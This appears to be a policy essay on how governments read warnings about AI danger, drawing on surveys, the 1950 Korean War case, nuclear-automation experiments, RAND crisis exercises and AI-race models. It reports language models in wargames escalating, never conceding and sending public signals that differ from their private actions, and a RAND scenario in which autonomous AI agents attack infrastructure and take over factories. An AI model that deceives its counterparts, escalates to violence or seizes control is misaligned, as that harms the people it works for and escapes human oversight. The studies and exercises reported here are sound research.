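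Two smaller experiments avoid the problem of the attack option. In January 2021, Pomeroy surveyed 269 American adults, telling some that US power had increased over the past ten years and the others that it had declined. The first group agreed more strongly that the United States faces many security threats, by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. In August 2023, 984 Americans considered Chinese military exercises near Taiwan, some with a 20-second timer. Time pressure raised ratings of China as a serious threat by 0.23 points and belief in its aggressive intentions by 0.18. The second experiment supports the link between hasty thinking and perceived threat, but it doesn't show that power makes people think hastily.

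### Evidence from officials and elites

Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including legislators, security officials, journalists and executives. Respondents who thought that Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to call the United States a threat. Each one-point increase on an index of these beliefs was associated with roughly double the odds of doing so, and with increases of 0.18 on five-point questions about the danger of NATO expansion and the hostility of Ukraine. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but the survey can't show which belief caused the other. People who trust Russian state television might believe both that Russia has recovered and that enemies surround it.

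The last piece of evidence comes from about 142 million words of American diplomatic records from the Cold War. Pomeroy analyzed them with a statistical model that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Words for a Soviet threat were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness, by 0.081 on a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in use. The difference was 0.079 for threats from China and 0.061 for threats from the Viet Cong.

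These documents are valuable because officials wrote them for each other, not for the public. But an official who describes a threat usually goes on to discuss what the United States can do about it. So words for strength and threat would appear together even if feeling strong didn't make anyone more afraid.

*Hawks Become Us*, which draws on an American experiment and five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, reports that people who felt their state was stronger than others put more faith in force and deterrence. That could affect how a government answers a warning even if it doesn't affect how threatening the warning seems.

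### Reconciling the two findings

Pomeroy's two main experiments fixed the chance of a nuclear attack at 10% in every condition. This isolates the psychological effect of power, but it removes an obvious reason for weak states to feel threatened, namely that a stronger neighbour may be more likely to attack. If Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero's participants inferred from their own weakness that they were in more danger, that inference would have affected their answers in a way that Pomeroy's design rules out.

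The two studies may also have measured different things. Pomeroy describes the earlier result as one about military threat, whereas the American experiment measured perceptions of aggressive intentions. Both findings could be right if weak states worry more about a neighbour's military power and strong states are more suspicious of a neighbour's intentions. A strong state would then see a weak sender as less dangerous but more hostile, and in the table of training-run decisions both beliefs make it more likely to go ahead with the run.

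Other research is consistent with power having no effect. Pomeroy cites a study by Tomz and Weeks in which the military balance made no difference to support for aggression. Pomeroy also cites experiments by Tingley that had mixed results for rising and declining power, though Tingley designed them to study a different problem.

Applied to the United States and China, the findings give these predictions:

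| Who is reading the warning | Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero | Pomeroy |
|---|---|---|
| An American official who feels far ahead of China | Sees less threat | Sees more threat, and is readier to strike first |
| A Chinese official who feels far behind the United States | Sees more threat | Sees less threat |
| A Chinese official who feels that China is rising | No separate prediction | Sees more threat than one who feels that China is declining |

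Pomeroy expects that if both governments felt they were ahead, each would see more threat in the other, and considers this the most worrying case. It could arise in AI, where one side may judge who is ahead by its models and the other by its factories or its army.

The table is an extrapolation, because both studies measure how the receiver's relative power affects its sense of threat. Neither varies the sender of a warning while keeping the wording the same, and in Pomeroy's nuclear scenarios the neighbour issues no warning. The effects are also modest. In the American experiment, the effect of power on perceived hostility was about as large as the gap between men and the other participants (0.26 points), so which official reads a warning might matter as much as the balance of power.

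### How Washington read China's warning in 1950

Zhou Enlai's warning before China entered the Korean War shows how officials in a much stronger state responded to an explicit message from a weaker one. By late September 1950, American-led United Nations forces had driven the North Korean army out of most of the South. On 27 September President Harry Truman authorised General Douglas MacArthur to pursue it across the 38th parallel. Late on 2 October (some records give the 3rd), Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, because Washington had no reliable direct channel to Beijing.

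In the Chinese record, *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China would not sit by but would *guan*, a verb that can mean "deal with" or "take charge of". He also called for an end to the fighting, the withdrawal of foreign troops and a peaceful settlement through the United Nations. When Panikkar objected that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, before India could do anything useful, Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

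The version that reached Washington was more specific. On 5 October, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) told American embassies that China would send troops into North Korea if US forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. One would expect a defensive warning to make intervention likely if the opponent takes a particular step and unlikely otherwise, as this one did.

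American diplomats had also heard that China feared an American attack. On 29 September, the ambassador in Moscow passed on a report from Panikkar (Kirk, 1950, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). Panikkar reported that Chinese leaders favoured intervention because they were convinced that the United States meant to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader they had defeated in the civil war.

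Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, found in American archives that officials disagreed about the warning. Kirk called it a ploy. Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state, and to a lesser degree Dean Acheson, the secretary, thought it was little more than blackmail. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that it "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia, thought it was probably a bluff but perhaps not entirely, and suggested sending only South Korean troops north, which would have continued the war within the limit Zhou had set. The government sent American troops across anyway.

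Many who doubted the warning pointed to China's military weakness. When Truman asked at Wake Island about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, MacArthur answered "Very little." He said that China had no air force and could get only 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu River, and that there would be "the greatest slaughter" if the Chinese tried to reach Pyongyang (*Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*, compiled by Bradley, 1950).

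Chinese troops began crossing into Korea at about the time of that meeting. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, which reproduces a US Army history, estimates that about 80,000 crossed between 14 October and 1 November. Ovodenko puts the whole force at more than 300,000. On 25 November it began an offensive that drove the United Nations forces into retreat.

The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), an estimate prepared for the president three days before the Wake Island conference, shows how analysts treated China's weakness as a reason to doubt that it would intervene. They judged that Chinese ground forces could intervene effectively but not necessarily decisively, since they lacked air and naval support. They wrote that China's leaders "undoubtedly fear the consequences of war with the US" because such a war would endanger the regime's existence. They concluded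 that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on global war.

The analysts had accepted that a weak state has much to fear from a strong one. But they treated China's fear only as a reason to stay out of the war, although Panikkar had reported that it was China's reason for going in. They also treated their judgment of whether China could win as evidence of whether it would fight. An analyst could make the same mistake about AI by concluding that a rival won't attempt a cyberattack because it would probably fail.

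Weakness can't have been the only reason for the CIA's doubts, because the same document called a Chinese invasion of French Indochina "improbable in 1950" even though the analysts thought China would almost certainly defeat the French in most of Vietnam. They noted that China had made no public statement that anyone could reasonably take as a commitment to invade Indochina. For Korea they had Zhou's statements and reached nearly the same verdict, so his words seem to have made little difference to the estimate.

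Other beliefs made the warning easier to dismiss. Most officials assumed that Moscow controlled Chinese policy, and Moscow was showing restraint. The CIA regarded India as biased against American policy in Korea and distrusted the warnings it relayed. Chinese statements also carried less weight because of earlier rhetoric. A report that the CIA (1950) circulated on 6 October described some remarks in a public speech by Zhou as "uttered many times in the past" and estimated that its passages on Korea pointed to "less drastic actions" than intervention. Even an official who believed the warning might have wanted to defy it. In a telegram to the State Department (1950) dated the same day, a diplomat reported telling the Indian official Bajpai that free countries should make clear to China that it would lose their sympathy if it intervened, and that this was no time for hesitation.

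Because so many causes were involved, we can't judge from one case how much weakness contributed. But the case is evidence against the idea that a strong state will naturally see a weaker one's warning as defensive. Officials who regarded China as an instrument of Soviet expansion thought it was hostile but unlikely to act. Their suspicion fits Pomeroy's findings, and MacArthur's lack of fear fits those of Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero.

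The officials who took the warning seriously worked for the same powerful state as the colleagues who didn't, so relative power can't explain the disagreement. Some of them knew China better. O. Edmund Clubb, who headed the Office of Chinese Affairs, had warned before Zhou's message that Chinese leaders might see the advance as a serious threat to their regime.

### An experiment with AI warnings

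A survey experiment could test the four-step argument directly by keeping the words of an AI warning the same and changing the sender. Participants would advise the government of Country A, which is about to start a large training run. Country B tells A that it will disable the data centre if the run begins and will take no action otherwise. B does not say how it would disable the data centre.

B's AI capability and its power to hurt would vary separately, giving four versions:

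| | B can reach the data centre with missiles | B has no such missiles |
|---|---|---|
| B's AI matches A's | Could attack by either means | Would have to rely on a cyberattack |
| B's AI is two years behind | Could still attack with missiles | Has no obvious way to attack |

Everything else would stay the same, including the two countries' wealth, systems of government, alliances and trade. Otherwise, participants might take "behind in AI" to mean poor or undemocratic. Pomeroy fixed seven such attributes in the American experiment for this reason. A's odds of a successful first strike on B should also stay the same, so that the results don't mix the effect of the sender's weakness with the effect of the receiver's opportunity to strike.

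Each participant would estimate the chance that B attacks if the run goes ahead, the chance that it attacks if the run doesn't, and the damage an attack would do. These answers would measure belief in the warning, perceived hostility and perceived danger separately. Participants would then decide whether to start the run.

If the four-step argument is right, people should think an unprovoked attack less likely when B is behind in AI, but still believe that B would respond to the run. If they react as Washington did in 1950, they will doubt that B would respond at all. When B has missiles that can reach the data centre, its AI capability should have little effect on whether people believe its threat. If the effect is large, people are treating weakness in AI as weakness in general.

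Another version of the experiment could replace the threat with a warning that the training run may produce a system nobody can control. If people found this warning more hostile when B had missiles, they would be interpreting it as a threat.

Detecting differences as small as Pomeroy's would require a large sample. Judging by the spread of answers in the American experiment, about 850 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.24-point effect of AI capability on a seven-point scale. Detecting whether the presence of missiles changes that effect by the same amount would take about four times as many people. A sample of 245, the size of the Russian elite survey, could reliably detect only effects of around 0.45 points or more. Researchers could therefore start with the public in the United States and China, first using unnamed countries and then real ones, and then test the clearest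 results with officials in exercises like those run by the research organisation RAND.

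## What experiments and exercises show when AI is part of a crisis

Unlike the experiment just proposed, a published one varied who controls the weapon instead of who sends the warning about AI. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British adults and Members of Parliament (MPs) to respond to a Russian nuclear threat in which either President Vladimir Putin or an automated system would decide whether to launch. Automation limits a leader's ability to back down, because a computer won't hold back a suicidal launch unless someone has programmed it to.

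### A nuclear threat controlled by a machine

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, which the United Kingdom must help defend as a fellow member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Half the participants in the first two studies read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given this order. The others read that Putin had also announced that Russia's AI would launch nuclear weapons automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that the agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

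Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. They also estimated the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
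| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No clear difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived risk of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No clear difference |

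In Study 1, 20% of participants who read about the automated system strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version they read.

In Study 2, a harder test, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, since a real system might let a human override the computer. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

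The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, but were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence across the three studies as "somewhat inconsistent" and suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from something so unusual. Each MP also read both versions, which may have encouraged different answers, although the paper cites research suggesting this is rarely a serious problem.

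The two versions differ in who decides, but Putin also makes an additional public announcement in the automated version. A leader who has announced a doomsday system would be embarrassed if it didn't work, so some of the extra credibility could come from the announcement. An experiment could separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of automation by having Putin announce publicly, in the other version, that he will make the decision himself.

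Schwartz and Horowitz also tested a threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. It was less credible and less effective than either explicit version. Governments that hint at "serious consequences" for a rival's AI programme may give up some credibility in return for the freedom to do nothing.

### When the machine might fire anyway

If what matters is how much crossing the line adds to the risk, as in the earlier training-run example, automation shouldn't have helped Putin much. It added 12.3 percentage points to the perceived chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line, but slightly more to the perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO didn't cross.

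Suppose that, with Putin in control, someone put these chances at 50% if the line was crossed and 20% if it was not. Crossing it would add 30 points of risk. With automation, the chances would rise to about 62% and 33%, so crossing would add 29 points. A person who cared only about that difference would have no more reason to hold back than before.

Yet in Study 1 the share of people strongly opposed to crossing nearly doubled. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. That would be reasonable if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off. If the system stayed on, the danger of an accident would remain. People may also have thought more about what would happen if NATO crossed the line than about what might happen if it didn't. The paper's finding that perceived credibility helps explain people's support for crossing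 fits this second possibility.

These results give some support to Lonergan's argument that automation weakens assurances. They also suggest that a threat may still work when the assurance is weaker, at least in a survey that takes a few minutes. A government that had lived with such a system for months might think harder about whether its restraint was making it any safer.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening in general and to increase support for military spending, but they found no clear effect on either. They suggest that a nuclear threat of any kind alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

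### Whether anyone would believe that the machine was on

Every participant who read about the automated system also read that two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz did this to compare strong versions of both threats, but it removed the main difficulty a real government would face.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), explains why a claim of automation would be hard to prove. A state is unlikely to share its computer code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over decisions this important, so outsiders have reason to doubt that they have. And if automation brings influence, a state can try to gain that influence by pretending its systems are automated.

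If a confirmed system adds 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use, a claim to have the system should add only about 3 points when the receiver thinks there is a 25% chance that it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a modest chance might make a government consider backing down. The MPs' answers are consistent with this, since the MPs became more cautious without becoming more convinced. But none of them had to decide whether the system was real.

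The receiver would have some evidence about the claim, including intercepted communications, human sources and the accuracy of the sender's earlier claims. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the claim is more plausible from a government losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

AI can introduce errors into intelligence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. China had sent no warning and made no threat. If a real warning had arrived that week, officials might have judged it partly by the false report.

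A state far behind in AI could still threaten to automate its nuclear launches, because the technology can be old. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Replacing that officer with a simple program would not require a frontier model. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to appeal most to the weaker side, such as a state that fears a more powerful nuclear rival will destroy its leadership in a first strike, or one that is losing a conventional war.

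The experiment can't show whether a stronger state would believe such a threat. The sender was always Russia, which has far more nuclear weapons than Britain but faced the whole of NATO. To learn how inequality matters, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a sender such as North Korea, keep the automated system the same, and compare the answers. People might find North Korea's threat just as believable but worry more about a malfunction.

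A little evidence suggests that specialists also respond to the presence of AI. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* summarises a talk by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on survey experiments with American national security practitioners. The use of AI by their own forces or a rival's significantly affected their decisions in a crisis. It isn't clear from the summary whether AI made them more or less willing to use force, so the finding can't settle the disagreement between the British public and the MPs.

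### Crises between language models

Other researchers have replaced human participants with AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

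In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models moved at the same time, and their possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

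Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides found each other credible, the conflict sped up. No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although some reduced the level of violence.

The finding about credibility is the most relevant to warnings, because governments usually hope that being believed will keep them safe. The models may have treated the threats as credible but not the assurances, especially since neither had information about whether the other was about to stop. If so, a state that focused only on making its threats more credible could cause the war it wanted to avoid.

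Time limits also made a large difference. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. There were too few games to support firm conclusions about either model, but they show that a model that seems cautious in one setting may not be in another.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, obtained very different results from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They ran three versions:

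- When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations.
- When League and Dawson gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
- When they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

In these games, giving one side a more ambitious goal led to war, but giving it more power didn't. If states behaved the same way, a government that received a warning would learn more by finding out what the sender wanted than by counting its weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let the players describe their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which difference between the games mattered.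 They also mention a competing explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training text that contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how to calm a crisis.

The structure of Payne's games may have encouraged aggression too. Every game had a winner, with one side defeating the other outright in 18 of the 21 and the final balance between them deciding the other three. Real governments can be content with a crisis that nobody wins, as the United States and the Soviet Union were several times. Payne's descriptions of the two states also combined military strength with the leader's temperament, so the games can't isolate the effect of being weaker.

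Such games are good evidence of how a particular model behaves under particular instructions. That matters if governments use these models for advice, which Payne notes defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring. A model that never recommends a concession could affect how a government answers a warning. But the games are weak evidence of how human leaders would react, because a model playing a president has no citizens to lose and no army that might refuse an order. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

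### American officials facing an AI crisis

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people usually play the senior officials who advise the American president, and they discuss a crisis that changes halfway through. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task, though RAND stresses that the definition is contested. In an introduction to the series, Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, which include Cyber Surprise, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency.

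*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

Participants all had the same intelligence about China, so their disagreement over how to respond came mainly from their beliefs about what AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

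China did not threaten anyone in this scenario. Some participants still wanted to act against its AI progress, because they thought coming second would be dangerous whatever China intended. An assurance from Beijing would probably not have satisfied them, since they were worried about what China would be able to do later. It might have had more effect on participants who already wanted an understanding with China.

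Participants also wanted to know whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month schedule implied one claim about what was possible, and the American company made another. A government might have as much trouble checking claims from its own country's companies as checking those from a rival.

The attacker's identity is the central problem in Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, another report in the series, ran four times. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. At first nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

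| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading |

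Participants regarded confronting China and seeking its help as incompatible. If the United States wrongly blamed China and sent forces towards Taiwan, it would alienate the country whose help it most needed. But it might invite the real attacker to help secure its networks if it wrongly blamed a rogue AI.

They also said that they would act more aggressively if they were uncertain about further attacks. This would make it harder to calm such a crisis with an early message. A Chinese statement that the attack came from an AI system nobody controlled would arrive when American officials knew least and felt the most pressure to act.

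Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Participants also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are taking over factories. In all four runs, participants concluded that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel to Beijing would be helpful. They wanted to set up the channel before any crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger.

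The four groups' agreement is more impressive because their members were very different. Of the 50 places across the four runs, seven went to current or former senior officials, ten to current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and other organisations. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, compared with only one of the 12 people in the third.

The agreement is still weaker evidence than a survey result. Smith and colleagues don't report votes, and RAND's analysts identified the main issues from notes of the discussions. Participants also considered options prepared by the exercise's designers, who made small changes to the scenario and those options between runs. Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view.

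### Who plays the other government

Neither Two Moonshots nor Robot Insurgency had a team playing China, so the participants who wanted a back channel never found out whether China would respond. A Chinese team might have suspected that the rogue AI was an American weapon, or that a request to lock down networks together was an attempt to learn about Chinese systems. It might also have asked why the United States was moving ships towards Taiwan while asking for help.

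The exercise also removed any doubt among participants about who was responsible. The Americans learned from a reliable source that no government was behind the attack, much as the British participants learned from their intelligence agencies that Putin's system was on. Neither group had to decide whether to believe a rival. In a real crisis, the two governments might reach different conclusions about the same attack, or reach the same conclusion a week apart.

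A better test would put two teams in separate rooms, give each only its own intelligence, and let them communicate only by messages. China's denial would be true in some runs and false in others. Researchers could then measure how often the American team believed it, and whether a back channel helped the team tell true denials from false ones. They could also vary which country led in AI to see whether a denial from the weaker side earned more trust.

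In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a simulated cyber crisis for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the members played the US government against an AI agent that could respond to their decisions. The agent, which played the Chinese government, was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

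But an agent trained this way draws mainly on what China has written about conflict and what others have caught it doing. The training material may include much less about how Chinese leaders weigh a private message or when they decide to stop. The agent's instructions may also mislead players. League and Dawson's AI players avoided war until one of them was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. If the designers of an exercise tell the agent to win, American players may conclude that Beijing ignores warnings when the instructions caused the agent's behavior.

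Weaker states that are not rivals of the United States face a different problem. They may be willing to believe an alarm about a dangerous model, but they can't check it without the cooperation of the company that built the model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND crisis exercises in which governments had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

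## Why a rival's alarm about AI danger may be taken for a manoeuvre

The governments in RAND's European exercises depended on the AI developer for information, but they had little reason to think the developer was trying to hold them back. A rival government also has trouble checking a warning about AI, and it knows that heeding the warning may benefit the sender.

Suppose one country's models are seven months ahead of another's. If the leader stops developing new models for seven months and its rival carries on, the lead disappears. If only the rival stops, the lead doubles. If both stop, the leader stays ahead for as long as the halt lasts, though the rival could use the time to build chip factories. So each country can gain by alarming the other into stopping. Either alarm could still be true, and a true alarm would benefit the government raising it as much as a false one, so the other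 government can't judge whether a warning is true by asking who gains from it.

### How suspicion weakens an alarm

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system poses a grave danger. An honest rival would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it were not. A manipulative rival would always warn.

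Suppose an AI danger is real in 20 of 100 situations. An honest rival warns in 18 of those 20, and in 8 of the other 80. A state certain that its rival is honest should therefore raise its belief in the danger from 20% to 69% when it hears a warning, because 18 of the 26 warnings are true. A dishonest rival, by contrast, is assumed to warn in all 100 situations. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival is honest, the state should expect 19 true warnings and 44 false ones, so a warning should raise its belief to only 30%.

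| Trust in the sender before the warning | Belief in the danger after it | Trust in the sender after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 21% |

The last column shows that a warning also makes the receiver more suspicious of the sender, because manipulative senders warn more often than honest ones. If a sender with 50% trust warned again on the basis of fresh evidence, the receiver's belief in the danger would rise only from 30% to 31%. A receiver that would accept a burdensome slowdown only if it thought the danger more likely than not would need to start with about 86% trust in the sender.

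A state with no advanced AI industry would gain less from a slowdown than a rival would, so a leading power might trust it more. But that state would probably also know less about the danger. If it were certainly honest but warned 60% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, its warning would raise the leading power's belief in the danger from 20% to 33%. A well-informed rival that the leading power thought 50% likely to be honest could raise it by about as much.

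Real senders rarely fit neatly into these two types, since a government may exaggerate a danger it sincerely believes in. The receiver then has to judge how far to discount the alarm, as well as whether to believe it.

### Two laboratories that don't trust each other

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this suspicion between two competing AI laboratories. Each has a private system that may warn it of danger. Each laboratory then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

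The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", named after the way some systems lag behind changes in the forces acting on them. The laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they act only when the risk is very high. As a result, they do not act together even when warnings are compelling.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each laboratory loses 10 by joining the safety project and avoids a loss of 50 if the danger is real. If both take part, the project is worthwhile when the danger is more than 20% likely. But a laboratory that acts alone also loses 30 to its rival, so it will do so only if the danger is more than 80% likely. If both put the danger at 54%, both would benefit from acting together, but neither will go first. If the rival's own model could cause the disaster anyway, acting alone would avoid a smaller expected loss, and the threshold would be above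 80%.

The paper also finds that a laboratory can damage trust by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose a harmless model gives an alarming result in 10% of tests. It would give two alarming results in two tests only 1% of the time, but at least two in ten tests 26% of the time. A rival that sees two alarming results without knowing how many tests were run can't tell whether they are strong evidence of danger.

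According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A plausible reason is that the rival would soon catch a sender that exaggerated. This is a problem for a leading state that wants to raise an alarm. If a danger appears only in the most advanced American model, a Chinese laboratory seven months behind may need about that long to see it in its own model. American laboratories can check a warning about a Chinese open-weight model much sooner, because they can download the model.

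The suspicion in this model should be at least as strong between states. A company that slows down needlessly loses revenue, while a government may fear for its country's security. Courts and regulators could also make two American companies both act. No authority can compel both the United States and China, so the trap should be harder for them to escape.

The comparison is weakest on verification. Intelligence agencies may discover whether a rival government is acting on its own warning, but governments also have more reason than companies to hide what their best systems can do. An American alarm may come from both a company that wants to sell its models and a government that wants to stay ahead, so Beijing has two motives to suspect. States can also use force, so a rival may hear an alarm as an excuse for sabotage. The paper therefore helps explain why a government might ignore a true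 alarm, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a danger must seem before a government acts.

### When a believed alarm speeds up the race

Even a government that believes an alarm may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI, including the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is. In the model, a warning shot has little effect unless it leads to measures that change what the players gain by winning, such as liability for the harm they cause. A warning shot can even speed up the race if a player thinks it would handle AI more safely than its rival.

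Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins the AI race and 20% if its rival wins. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, winning reduces the government's expected loss by 10. If an alarm convinces it that the loss would be 1,000, winning reduces the expected loss by 100. Believing the alarm therefore gives the government more reason to hurry.

An alarm can also reveal how capable the sender is. A company that warns that its AI agents could soon take over much of the internet is also describing an ability that its rival may lack. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are.

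In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety uses up resources, so the state's performance in the race, k, is x − s. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory for the rival is worth 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the two. The first state's chance of winning is:

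e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance matters. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10.

The formula shows why close rivals cut safety. Two equally capable states with safety levels of 0.8, enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 10 each expect a payoff of 0.60. If one cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% and its expected payoff to about 0.62. If the other does the same, both expect about 0.53, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 30%. A state already 0.5 ahead in capability would gain almost nothing by cutting safety, because it would probably win anyway.

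Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to reduce safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. To illustrate the dangers of ignorance, they cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

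American leaders talk as though a great deal depends on who wins the AI race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". If Bessent is right, a state warning its rival about AI danger faces a hard choice about how much evidence to share. Detailed evidence would make the warning easier to verify, but could also show the rival that the race is close.

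### The warnings of September 2026

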